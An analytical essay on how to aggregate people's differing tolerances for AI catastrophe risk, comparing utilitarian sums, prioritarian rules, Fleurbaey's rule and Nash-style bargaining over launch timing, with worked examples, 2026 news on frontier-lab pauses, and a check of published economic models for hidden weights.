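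The argument works for Hugo and Ida. Their thresholds of 50% and 2% average 26% under range normalization. If each gave the other's interests as much weight as their own, both thresholds would become 26% and the average would stay the same. If Hugo did this but Ida did not, the average would fall to 14%.

Concern for future generations can't cancel in this way, because people who don't exist yet can't care about Hugo or Ida in return. Suppose Hugo and Ida each care as much about the unborn as about themselves, and expect the unborn to do equally well after a pause or a success. Both thresholds then halve, which lowers the average to 13%. If they expected a success to be far better for the unborn than a pause, the average could rise. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may have preferences about possible future generations, but he leaves these out of his models.

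One critic in the online discussion attacked the simple model for equating a 97% chance that everyone dies with the certain death of 97% of people, in exchange for longer lives for any survivors. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the first is worse, because the survivors of the second could have children. The critic concluded that the paper mainly supplies justifications for a small group who would accept the deaths of almost everyone else in exchange for longer lives.

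Bostrom answered that he had not meant the model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the consequences are equally good or bad. He also said the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. The critic accepted this last point but noted that launching at a high risk can also be optimal in the more elaborate models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the optimal choice under Bostrom's timing formula is to wait 8.8 years and launch when the risk is 32%.

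Bostrom's reply about killing fairly answers the comparison between the two deals, but not the complaint about future people, whom the model leaves out of both deals. He told other critics that he doesn't endorse looking only at existing people as a complete moral view. He thinks it may be one part of a better view, so its consequences are worth working out.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the analysis leaves out his own concern for future generations. He also doubts that the models describe what living people want. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Häggström refuses to impose a risk as high as 95% on them for their own good, though someone could argue that they misunderstand their own interests.

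Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the society of ten, any majority must include at least two of the cautious people, so this rule allows a risk of up to 2%, or 20% if they vote purely out of self-interest. Bostrom had answered a similar complaint in the online discussion by pointing out that one can work out how different choices would affect people without deciding who should choose. That is true, but such an analysis doesn't replace consent, since a patient who reads one before surgery can still refuse the operation.

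Part of this dispute is about whether most people in fact care mainly about the living. Some commenters cited falling birth rates, and a survey in which people didn't find extinction uniquely bad when asked most directly, as evidence that they do. Others cited climate policy and rules for storing nuclear waste over hundreds of years as evidence that they don't. Bostrom thinks that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than everyone who might ever live. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people how much risk they would accept for themselves and how much they would accept if they also considered everyone who might come after them.

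The answers wouldn't settle whose interests count. A follower of Dworkin would leave people's concern for future generations out of the sum, however widespread and strong it was. Someone who thinks the unborn matter in their own right would object to ignoring them even if most people cared very little about them.

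## Giving priority to the worse off

A plain sum treats a year of life as equally valuable whoever gets it. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, a view Derek Parfit set out in a 1991 lecture. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, describe the usual way to put this into numbers, which is to apply the same concave function (one that rises more and more slowly) to everyone's welfare and add up the results. With a square root, going from 4 years of life to 9 counts as much as going from 49 to 64.

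Giving priority to the worse off is different from the idea that extra years lose value to the person who lives them. Bostrom explains the difference with a hundred-dollar bill. A poor person usually benefits more from it than a rich one. But suppose the rich person is out of cash and needs a taxi home, so both would benefit equally. A prioritarian would still give the money to the poor person, who is worse off overall.

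### Comparing levels as well as units

The scales discussed so far only had to make people's gains and losses comparable. Even fair utilitarianism used its poverty line only to fix each person's unit. A prioritarian also has to know who is worse off than whom, and can't learn this from vNM utilities because their zero is arbitrary. For example, adding 100 to all of Bob's utilities doesn't change which option has the highest sum, but it can change which has the highest sum of square roots, because Bob now looks better off and his gains count for less.

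Years of life have a natural unit and a fairly natural zero. Suppose that everyone in the society of ten values each year equally, that AI would mainly help the sick, and that Carl is now ill with five years to live. The following invented lifespans give everyone the same threshold as before.

| | Years left under a pause | Years left after a success | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six cautious people | 50 | 51 | 2% |
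| Three moderate people | 50 | 71 | 30% |
| Carl | 5 | 167 | 97% |

In a catastrophe, everyone has zero years left. Together, the ten people have 455 years left under a pause and about 687 after a successful launch, so a plain sum favours launching if the risk of catastrophe is below 1 − 455/687, or 34%.

### Transforming prospects or results

When the outcome is uncertain, the planner can apply the square root at either of two points. The ex ante version takes the square root of each person's expected welfare and adds these up. The ex post version takes the square root of each person's welfare in every possible outcome, adds these up within each outcome, and then takes the expected value of the total. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, stress that the planner applies either version before knowing the outcome, even though "ex post" means "after the fact".

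In their example, a planner chooses between two policies for Janet and John, who start out equally well off. One policy gives each of them 400 units of well-being. The other gives 900 to one of them and nothing to the other, with equal chances. If both start from zero and each person's well-being is scored by its square root, the safe policy scores 20 + 20 = 40. The ex ante version uses each person's expected well-being, which is 450 under the gamble, so the gamble scores 42.4 and ranks above the safe policy. The ex post version uses the well-being each person ends up with. One of them is certain to end up with nothing, so the gamble scores 30 and ranks below the safe policy.

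For the society of ten, the square roots add up to 65.9 under a pause and 81.1 after a success. The ex post version therefore favours a launch if

81.1·(1 − x) > 65.9, or x < 19%.

In the ex ante version, each person's expected years are 1 − x times their years after a success. The condition becomes

81.1·√(1 − x) > 65.9, or x < 34%.

So the ex post version is much more cautious than a plain sum, while the ex ante version gives almost the same answer as the sum. The ex ante version gives great weight to Carl's first extra years because he is by far the worst off under a pause. But at a 34% risk, a launch would give him the best prospects of all, with an expected 110 years compared with 34 for each cautious person, so most of his gain gets little weight.

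A logarithm gives more priority to the worse off than a square root does. It raises the ex ante threshold to 37% and lowers the ex post threshold to zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so in the ex post version even a one-in-a-billion risk of leaving people with no years would outweigh any benefit.

That extreme result depends on where the welfare scale's zero is set. Suppose the planner also counts the years people have already lived, and Carl is 75 while the other nine are 35. Nobody's welfare is then zero in a catastrophe, and the ex post threshold with a logarithm rises from zero to 19%. With a square root, it rises from 19% to 25%. The plain sum still gives 34%, because past years add the same amount to every option.

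### Bostrom's argument for an earlier launch

Bostrom argues that priority for the worse off probably shortens the best timeline to superintelligence. People who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose and more to gain from a launch, and the old and the sick are less able to wait for better odds. People in poor countries also tend to have less time left, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years among people now alive is considerably smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

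Lifespan can also be part of what makes someone badly off, and Bostrom considers four ways to count it.

If people with fewer years remaining are worse off, the old get extra weight, which shortens the timeline. If people who have already had fewer years are worse off, the young get extra weight, which favours waiting. Bostrom thinks this second view is mistaken. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, and a single dose that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived less so far.

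If we count total lifespan, the two have equal claims. In rich countries, this again favours an earlier launch, because the young can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress and will probably live longer in total than people who are now about 80. Bostrom finds the effect less clear in poor countries, where many children die in infancy. If a breakthrough in life extension were likely even without advanced AI, people who would die before it arrived would count as much worse off than everyone else, which would strengthen the case for an early launch.

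On the "full cup" view, which Bostrom rejects, a life counts as full at about age 70. The young count as worse off because they can't be sure of living that long, and an early AI launch could make them less likely to. The old get less weight because they have already had their full share. This weighting makes the best timeline significantly longer.

The next table shows how much the choice matters in the society of ten. Each person's years count in inverse proportion to how well off they are under a pause, so someone half as well off gets twice the weight. The other nine people are again 35. The full cup row also gives no value to years after 70.

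| Who counts as worse off | Threshold if Carl is 75 | Threshold if Carl is 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (plain sum) | 34% | 34% |
| People with fewer years remaining | 77% | 77% |
| People who have had fewer years | 24% | 34% |
| People with shorter total lives | 35% | 47% |
| People who fall short of 70 (full cup) | 0% | 14% |

The 77% matches the figure on the present-life scale because dividing each person's years by the number they have left makes all present lives count equally. A planner could therefore reach the highest figure in the table either by counting all lives equally or by giving priority to the dying.

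### Fixed weights and a shrinking gain

The weights in that table depend only on how people fare under a pause. Each of Carl's 162 extra years counts ten times as much as anyone else's, although after the first 46 he would already have as much time left as a cautious person after a success. A square root gives his first extra years a high weight and his last ones a low weight. It also makes the nine healthy people's possible losses count for more, because a catastrophe would take them down to zero.

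Fixed weights are a good approximation when a policy changes people's welfare only slightly. The approximation fails badly for a launch, which could turn the worst-off person into the best-off one or kill everybody. Weighting each person by the slope of the square root at their welfare under a pause gives a threshold of 56%, while applying the square root directly to welfare gives 34% ex ante and 19% ex post.

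Bostrom's claim is about when to launch, so the next table also includes waiting. The risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Each person's annual risk of dying is constant, at one in 50 for the nine healthy people and one in five for Carl until the launch. The ex post version takes the square root of the number of years each person actually goes on to live.

| How the planner gives priority | Highest acceptable risk, if the choice is now or never | Best wait |
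|---|---|---|
| No priority | 34% | 29 years |
| Square root, ex post | 19% | 30 years |
| Square root, ex ante | 34% | 25 years |
| Fixed weights from the slope of the square root | 56% | less than 2 years |
| Fixed weights in proportion to 1/years left | 77% | none |

Bostrom claims that giving extra weight to the interests of the worse off shortens timelines. With fixed weights, it shortens them enormously. In the ex ante version, it shortens them by only about four years, and in the ex post version it makes them slightly longer. His paper doesn't specify which version the claim refers to, so the claim needs that detail before anyone relies on it.

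These results don't depend on Carl gaining so much more than the others. If success gave all ten people 1,400 years, the now-or-never threshold would be 97% with no priority, 98% with weights inversely proportional to years left, and 82% with a square root applied ex post.

Bostrom identifies one effect that favours waiting. If people's interests include the welfare of those they love, giving extra weight to the old also gives extra weight to the younger people they care about. He considers this effect subtle, probably rightly.

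### Refusing a gamble that everyone accepts

The ex post version can override a unanimous choice. If Carl were the only person in society, he would accept a launch at any risk below 97%. The square root gives 5 years a value of 2.24 and 167 years a value of 12.9, so the planner would allow a launch only at risks below 83%. In a society of ten Bobs, everyone would accept a risk of up to 2%, but the planner's limit would be 1%.

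This happens because the planner's square root adds risk aversion to each person's own. Adler and colleagues confirm that ex post prioritarianism conflicts with unanimity even when everyone faces exactly the same risk. Adler and Sanchirico show that a similar conflict must arise in some cases for any rule that gives weight to equality ex post. They still conclude that a planner who cares only about well-being must judge results, and should give up the principle that a policy with better prospects for everyone is always better.

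The extra caution also appears when a planner decides how much to consume now and how much to leave for an uncertain future. Adler and Treich (2016), in *Consumption, Risk and Prioritarianism*, find that, under standard assumptions, an ex ante prioritarian always consumes more now than a utilitarian. An ex post prioritarian usually consumes less.

*Ex ante prioritarianism and negative-leaning utilitarianism do not override individual interests*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the ex ante version because it avoids overriding people in this way. Under this version, people may risk great suffering for great bliss in their own lives, but the planner can still refuse to make one person suffer for another's bliss.

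Another argument for the ex ante version comes from Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's article. Suppose the planner has one prize and can either give it to Janet or toss a coin between her and John. One of them gets the prize either way, so a planner who looks only at results is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives John a fair chance.

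Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations* (a 2009 working paper published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2010), answers that if a fair chance matters, losing a fair lottery is a different result from never having had a chance. He argues that the welfare numbers should include that difference, and that the objection no longer applies once they do. Some critics add that a planner who cares about equal chances would want to toss the coin again as soon as Janet had won. Defenders of the ex ante version can reply that John has already had his chance.

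Fleurbaey mainly objects to how the ex ante version evaluates policies that are certain to end badly. Suppose climate change will either help people near the poles and harm those near the equator, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution of well-being will be much worse than without climate change. But if nobody knows which group will suffer, everyone's expected welfare can stay the same, so the change counts as harmless under the ex ante version.

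He proposes a rule that avoids both problems. For each possible result, the planner finds the level of welfare that would be just as good as that result if everybody had it, which economists call the equally distributed equivalent. The planner then takes the expected value of that level. If the planner uses square roots, the level is the square of the average square root of people's welfare. For Janet and John, the risky policy comes to 15², or 225, so the planner chooses the safe 400, as in the ex post version. In the society of ten, the level is 43.4 years under a pause, 65.8 after a success and zero after a catastrophe, so the threshold is 34%. The threshold would still be 97% for Carl alone and 2% for a society of ten Bobs.

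The 34% matches the ex ante figure because a catastrophe leaves everyone with zero years, so each person's expected years shrink by the same proportion. For the same reason, a planner using this rule never rejects a launch that all ten people accept, as long as the planner counts only remaining years and uses a square root.

Fleurbaey doesn't think unanimity always deserves this much respect. When Janet and John both accept a gamble that one of them is sure to lose, they agree only because neither knows who the loser will be. If the two would instead win or lose together, no outsider can know in advance that the gamble will turn out badly for one of them, so overruling them is much harder to defend.

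The UK experiment by Cooper and colleagues fits this distinction. Most participants, whatever their politics, disliked inequality in life satisfaction across society more than they disliked risk in their own lives. That gives a planner some reason to add their own curve when people will end up unequal, but no reason to be more cautious than ten Bobs who will share the same result.

### One fate for everyone

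An AI catastrophe would kill all ten people or none of them. Suppose Janet and John each have 50 years left under a pause and 100 after a success, so both accept any risk of death below 50%. They might share that risk, so that both die or neither does, or each might face it independently.

| Rule, with a square root | Both live or both die | Independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante priority | 50% | 50% |
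| Ex post priority | 29% | 29% |
| Fleurbaey's rule | 50% | 38% |

Under Fleurbaey's rule, the launch is more acceptable because people share the same fate. If the expected number of deaths is the same, a danger that is certain to kill one of two people is the worst, independent risks come next, and a danger that kills both or neither is the most acceptable. Fleurbaey admits that preferring the shared danger to independent risks goes against many people's intuitions. He calls the special fear of catastrophe an illusion that comes from worrying about later generations, whom his model already includes among the people affected.

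That reply doesn't work for extinction, because his model has a fixed population and extinction determines whether later generations exist. Someone who thinks extinction is especially bad because it prevents future lives isn't making the mistake he describes.

Adler and colleagues show why ex post priority treats shared and separate fates alike. Suppose a coin toss will give Janet 2 on heads and 0 on tails. John either gets the same as she does or gets 0 on heads and 2 on tails. Fleurbaey's rule ranks the first arrangement higher because Janet and John end up equal. Ex post priority evaluates each person's prospects separately, and those prospects are the same in both arrangements, so it ranks the two equally.

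They prove that no rule can satisfy three conditions at once. The rule would have to be indifferent between two equal gambles if everyone's expected welfare is the same in both, prefer an equal division of any given total, and ignore people whose prospects aren't affected. Ex post priority violates the first condition, a plain sum violates the second, and Fleurbaey's rule violates the third.

If a rule violates the third condition and the planner includes past generations, how well they lived can affect how much risk the living may take. Fleurbaey finds this less strange than it sounds. Under one family of his rules, the living may gamble freely unless bad luck could leave them worse off than their ancestors, an exception he compares to ideas about sustainability. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, look for rules that meet a similar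 independence condition and arrive at either a utilitarian sum or a special multiplicative form. In the multiplicative form, a dead person's welfare doesn't affect the choice because it multiplies the score of every option by the same number.

A catastrophe would kill everyone at the same time, Ida at 10 and Carl at 75. If the planner counts total lifespans, this is a very unequal result, and Fleurbaey's rule is less favourable to a launch. With Carl at 75 and the other nine at 35, the threshold falls from 34% to 30%, partly because Carl no longer counts as so much worse off under a pause. If the other nine were 10 instead, with the same number of years ahead of them, the threshold would fall to 27%.

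## Bargaining over the pace with a pause as the default

Adding up utilities and giving priority to the worse off both require comparing one person's gains with another's. Bargaining theory can avoid this by identifying an agreement that people would accept if each compared it only with what they would get without any agreement. Economists call this default outcome the disagreement point.

### Nash's solution

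In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the option with the largest product of gains,

(u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2) × … × (u_n − d_n),

where d_i is person i's utility at the disagreement point. Options that leave anyone worse off than the default don't qualify. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten makes every option's product ten times as large, so the same option still wins. Adding a constant to his utilities changes nothing either, because the constant drops out of u_i − d_i. The planner therefore doesn't need a common unit.

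Nash derived the product from four axioms. Bargainers shouldn't settle for an option if another would be better for all of them. Two people in the same position should gain the same amount. Rescaling someone's utilities shouldn't change the agreement. Finally, if bargainers would choose an option from a list, they should still choose it after some of the other options are removed.

The proof for two people starts with the option that has the largest product of gains, measured in units that make each person's gain from it 1. No other option can give them a total gain above 2, because mixing a small chance of it into the first option would then create a gamble with a product above 1. The next step uses a longer list containing every pair of gains that adds up to 2 or less. The two people are in the same position on this list, so the first two axioms select the option that gives each of them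 1. The real list is shorter but still contains that option, so the last axiom selects it there too.

Suppose the society of ten has to choose between a permanent pause, which is also the default, and a single AI project with risk x. Person i gains w_i·(x_i − x) from a launch. The weights no longer matter, because they don't affect whether each person gains or loses. At any risk above 2%, the six cautious people lose, so they refuse and the pause stands. Adding a thousand people like Carl wouldn't change this. For a yes-or-no decision, Nash's solution gives the least tolerant person a veto, just as a strict right against imposed risk does.

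Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura (1979) used the same product to rank social outcomes, but measured everyone's utility from a state that is the worst for all of them. For the AI decision that state is catastrophe. Person i then gets w_i·(1 − x) from a launch and w_i·(1 − x_i) from a pause. The weights cancel again, and society launches if

(1 − x)^10 > 0.98^6 × 0.70^3 × 0.03, or x < 37%.

Nobody has a veto under this rule, but Carl has a lot of influence. Without him the limit would be 12%, and if his threshold rose to 99.9% the limit would be 56%. Neither version of the product requires choosing a unit, but moving the zero point from the pause to catastrophe raises the acceptable risk from 2% to 37%.

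### Bargaining over the launch date

People who disagree about whether to launch may still be able to agree on when. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work reduces it continuously at a rate of 20% a year, so that after t years it is

x(t) = 20% × e^(−0.2t).

Meanwhile, people die. The yearly risk of dying, m_i, is 1% for each cautious person, 2% for each moderate and 20% for Carl, who is seriously ill. A launch only benefits people who live to see it, so person i's gain over a permanent pause is

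w_i · e^(−m_i·t) · (x_i − x(t)).

The cautious people gain nothing until the risk has fallen to 2%, which takes 11.5 years. After that, each further year makes the launch safer but leaves everyone less likely to be alive for it. The product of the ten gains is largest when these two effects balance:

Σ 0.2·x / (x_i − x) = Σ m_i = 0.32.

This happens when the risk is 0.41%, after about 19 years. The next table compares that date with the ones other rules would choose.

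| Rule | Best delay | Risk at launch | Carl's chance of living to see it | Average number of deaths before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-life sum | None | 20% | 100% | 0 |
| Nash product, catastrophe as zero | 4 years | 9.2% | 46% | 1.0 |
| Range-normalized sum | 11 years | 2.1% | 11% | 2.1 |
| Nash product, pause as default | 19 years | 0.4% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Equal-gain sum | 24 years | 0.2% | 1% | 3.4 |

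With a pause as the default, Carl almost certainly dies waiting, and on average one of the moderates and one of the cautious people die too. An immediate launch has a 20% chance of killing all ten, or two deaths on average. So on average, more people die before and during the launch under the agreement than if the group launched at once. The cautious people still insist on the agreement because they would rather keep the pause forever than accept a 20% risk.

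Carl's illness affects the agreed date. His 20% makes up more than 60% of the 0.32 in the formula, and if he were as healthy as Bob, the launch would come about four years later. The size of his gain has no effect, because multiplying it by a thousand multiplies the product by a thousand at every date.

The range-normalized sum gives a date when the risk is still 2.1%, slightly more than the cautious people would accept in a bargain.

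In Bostrom's timing model, very slow safety progress favours an earlier launch, since waiting barely lowers the risk while people go on dying. Under Nash's solution with a pause as the default, it favours a later one. If the risk fell by only 5% a year, the ten people would agree to wait 59 years, because the cautious wouldn't accept a launch in the first 46 years.

### Equal shares of the possible gain

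Nash's solution can leave a person worse off when new options appear that favour them. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a solution that avoids this flaw by giving each bargainer the same fraction of the most they could gain from any agreement that nobody would reject.

Bob's favourite launch date is 27 years from now. Carl would like to launch immediately, but the earliest date Bob would tolerate is 11.5 years away. If they wait 14.6 years, each gets about 55% of his best possible gain. Nash's solution gives nearly the same wait, 14.9 years.

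The two solutions differ more for the society of ten. Peitler and Schlag note that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution applies only to two people. One way to extend it is to choose the date that maximizes the smallest share anyone gets of their best possible gain. That date is still 14.6 years away, because adding five more people like Bob doesn't change anyone's share, and the moderates get 97% of their best possible gain then. Nash's solution is to wait 19 years, because its product includes the cautious people's gain six times.

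Peitler and Schlag prove that neither solution could come from a planner who ranks gambles in the vNM way. Suppose Janet and John bargain over the single prize in Diamond's example, and neither gets it if they fail to agree. Under both solutions, the coin toss is the best choice and is strictly better than giving the prize to either of them outright. But a vNM planner can't prefer a gamble to both of its possible results.

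One proposal is to add up people's shares instead, where a person's share is their gain over the default divided by the most they could gain from an agreement acceptable to everyone. For the society of ten, this gives a delay of about 23 years, because each cautious person's small possible gain counts as much as Carl's large one.

This objection is serious for a planner who has to rank many policies consistently. It matters less for people negotiating a single agreement, because they only need terms each of them can accept.

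### Compensation and safety spending

Bargainers can sometimes agree by changing what is on offer. At a fixed risk of 20%, Bob would accept a launch only if the gain from success over the pause were about 12 times as large as it is now. Extra consumption alone may not be enough, since no amount of it justifies a 20% risk in Jones's model with a γ of 2.

It is easier to compensate Carl for waiting. If the others paid for treatment that halved his yearly risk of dying, the agreed wait would lengthen from 19 years to 21, but his chance of surviving it would rise from 2% to 12%.

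Spending on safety helps more. If the risk fell by 40% a year instead of 20%, Nash's solution would be to launch after 11 years at a risk of 0.2%. Carl's chance of seeing the launch would be 11%, and the cautious people would get a safer and earlier launch. The extra spending therefore benefits both sides if it speeds up safety work and doesn't cost more than they gain.

### What happens now without an agreement

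A permanent pause is a convenient default for a calculation, but events in the second half of 2026 suggest that AI development would continue if talks failed. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, published in August, Siegler (2026) compared the leading AI companies to cars in a race under a caution flag. The companies seemed to have slowed down without a formal agreement. Two possible formal structures were a White House plan to vet advanced models before release and a standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

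In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He also warned that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call. President Trump rejected a slowdown two days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

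OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models the same month. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

Anthropic then delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), six weeks matters to the company because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

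The six-week delay probably has little effect on the overall pace. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because other research continues. He expects more from a rule Amodei wants in law, which would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. He estimates that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These estimates don't cover the effect of additional safety work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees. Those moves could reduce the risk more than a few days of waiting would.

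Nash's solution also assumes that people keep their agreements, and outsiders can't yet check whether a company has paused. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal leaves out who would verify the limits and what would happen to a company that broke them.

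Governments have made more progress on verification than on pace. On 3 December, companies that had signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The agreed milestones don't limit how fast anyone develops models.

Britain wants the G20 countries to sign an agreement on AI in November 2027. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts this with the position of Trump, who dismisses international guardrails and prioritizes winning the race against China. According to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), the British plan needs American and Chinese support. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*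 reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has warned of "significant limitations" in current safety techniques. The institute sees no reliable evidence that these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, so the launch-date example may be too optimistic in assuming that risk falls steadily.

### Bargaining under the threat of a race

If development continues when talks fail, the cautious people have much less bargaining power. Suppose failure would lead to a race that ends in a launch after three years and leaves no time for safety work, so the risk is still 20%. Nash's solution is a launch after about 3.1 years at a risk of 10.7%. Bob accepts more than five times his usual limit because the race would be even worse for him. With a permanent pause as the default, the risk would have been 0.4%.

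If Carl could launch immediately at a 20% risk, he would refuse to wait at all, because any delay would reduce his chance of living to see the launch by more than it improved his chance of surviving it. The veto would pass from the most cautious person to the boldest without any change in preferences, only because Carl could act without the others' consent.

The real negotiators would be companies and governments, and some of them may have better alternatives to a deal than they think. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American progress. If American companies held back their models for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of newer models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably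 slow down without an agreement and keep its lead. If so, an American government that wanted to slow down but couldn't get a deal would not have to race at full speed.

Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Because the pause lasts only as long as the talks, the actual disagreement point is a slower race, which would still give cautious people a better position than a race at full speed.

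### A moral default or a realistic one

Taking the race as the default seems unfair to Bob. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint prefers that to being shot, but this doesn't make the exchange fair. If Bob has a right not to have a deadly risk imposed on him, he shouldn't have to accept a 10.7% risk to avoid a 20% one. Treating the race as the default also gives every developer a reason to get closer to launch before talks begin.

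This argument supports a moral default, meaning what each person is entitled to if nobody agrees to anything else. But people disagree about what that is. Bob would choose the pause, but Carl never consented to that either. Nash's solution can't settle the disagreement, because someone has to choose the default before the bargaining starts. The planner avoids comparing Bob's and Carl's utilities but still has to decide which of them has the stronger claim.

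The case for a realistic default is that an agreement has to last. A company or government that could do better by launching alone has a reason to break a promise to wait 19 years, however fair the promise was. Bob might also harm himself by refusing to bargain under the threat of a race, since refusing would probably lead to the race. Even people who think the threat is wrong may sensibly accept the 10.7% risk if they can't otherwise prevent the 20% one.

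A planner asking how much risk society should accept has more reason to use a moral default, because a person's ability to endanger others doesn't make it right to do so. A negotiator deciding whether to sign a deal has to use the realistic default. The difference between 0.4% and 10.7% shows how much the cautious people lose because others can go ahead without them. They could recover some of that loss through a law that stopped anyone from launching without an agreement, if the government could enforce it and other countries did the same. But the law would also give the most cautious person a veto, and Bostrom warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

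## Checking a result for hidden weights and exaggerated claims

Suppose a minister receives a study that puts society's acceptable risk of an AI catastrophe at 77%. The analysts list the ten people's thresholds and say they normalized everyone's utilities before adding them up, but they leave out the weights. The minister can still learn a good deal about how they got 77%, mostly with simple arithmetic.

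### Write out the weights

Any figure that comes from adding utilities is a weighted average of the individual thresholds. Nine of the ten people have thresholds of 30% or less. If Carl has a share s of the total weight, the average can't exceed

97%·s + 30%·(1 − s).

For the result to reach 77%, one person's share of the weight, s, must be at least 70%. By the same reasoning, the six cautious people must have at least 95% of the weight for the result to be 3.2%.

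Unequal weights are harder to detect when the figure is close to the plain average of 19.9%, because their effects can cancel out. A planner who ignored the three moderates and gave Carl 1.4 times the weight of a cautious person would also get 19.9%. The minister should therefore ask for the weights even when the figure looks reasonable.

Published models seldom include explicit weights. In Jones's 2023 model, identical people gain and lose together, so population size cancels out. If everyone has the same threshold, every set of weights gives the same average. His 4.9% threshold therefore applies to one kind of person, with average American consumption.

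With the same formula and a γ of 2, someone who consumes a quarter as much as the average American would accept a 21% risk. Adding the two people's utilities gives a joint threshold of 12.7%. Converting both people's utilities into dollars first would lower it to 5.8%. An extra dollar adds 16 times as much utility for the poorer person, so the conversion divides that person's weight relative to the American's by 16.

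In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones again uses a single representative person. He runs many simulations with different values for the extinction risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of safety spending, and finds that the best level of spending averages more than 8% of GDP. The simulations differ because he is unsure of these values, but each one has only one kind of person, so the spread of results doesn't show how much people disagree.

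Bostrom adds up years of life, which weights each person by the number of years they would have after a success. As the case of Hugo and Ida showed, this agrees with range normalization if everyone would then live for 1,400 years and values every year equally.

The two methods no longer agree if AI adds only 20 years to each life. Someone with 10 years left would have 30 if AI succeeds, which gives a threshold of 67%, while someone with 70 years left would have 90, which gives a threshold of 22%. Range normalization gives them a joint threshold of 44%. Summing life-years gives 33%, because the younger person counts three times as much. A reader who sees only the average remaining lifespans of 40 and 60 years wouldn't notice the difference.

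### A parameter that can stand for who decides

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, compares two futures. In one, people stay in charge and the economy grows 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over all important decisions. If its goals match human welfare, the economy grows 5% to 40% a year, and if they don't, everyone dies at once. A planner with a single utility function accepts the takeover if the chance of immediate extinction is low enough.

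The planner's risk aversion, θ, plays the same role as Jones's γ. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would tolerate a 45% risk of extinction at θ = 1 but only 0.28% at θ = 1.5. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 0.0028%, but the table has 0.0028 as a probability, which is 0.28%.)

Growiec and Prettner prefer risk-aversion values above 1, because most estimates for individuals are in that range. They add that a value of 1 or less could partly represent a decision by a few unusually risk-tolerant leaders. Moving from 0.28% to 45% can therefore mean that people care less about risk than economists thought, or that most people no longer have a say. The planner's formula is the same in both cases, so a reader has to ask which one the analyst meant.

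The results also depend heavily on which level of consumption is assigned zero utility. Death has a utility of zero, and so does life at a minimum level of consumption, which is set to 1. The published thresholds fit a present consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum, probably because the calculation measures consumption in dollars a year and so treats one dollar a year as the minimum. At θ = 1.5, people then already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so even infinite wealth could add almost nothing. If present consumption were 100 times the minimum instead, the tolerated risk would rise from 0.28% to about 6%.

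We can also see the problem by calculating how many years of consumption a year of life is worth in the model. Jones sets this number to six. The last column of the next table combines Jones's value with Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates.

| θ | Published tolerated risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerated risk if that value is six |
|---|---|---|---|
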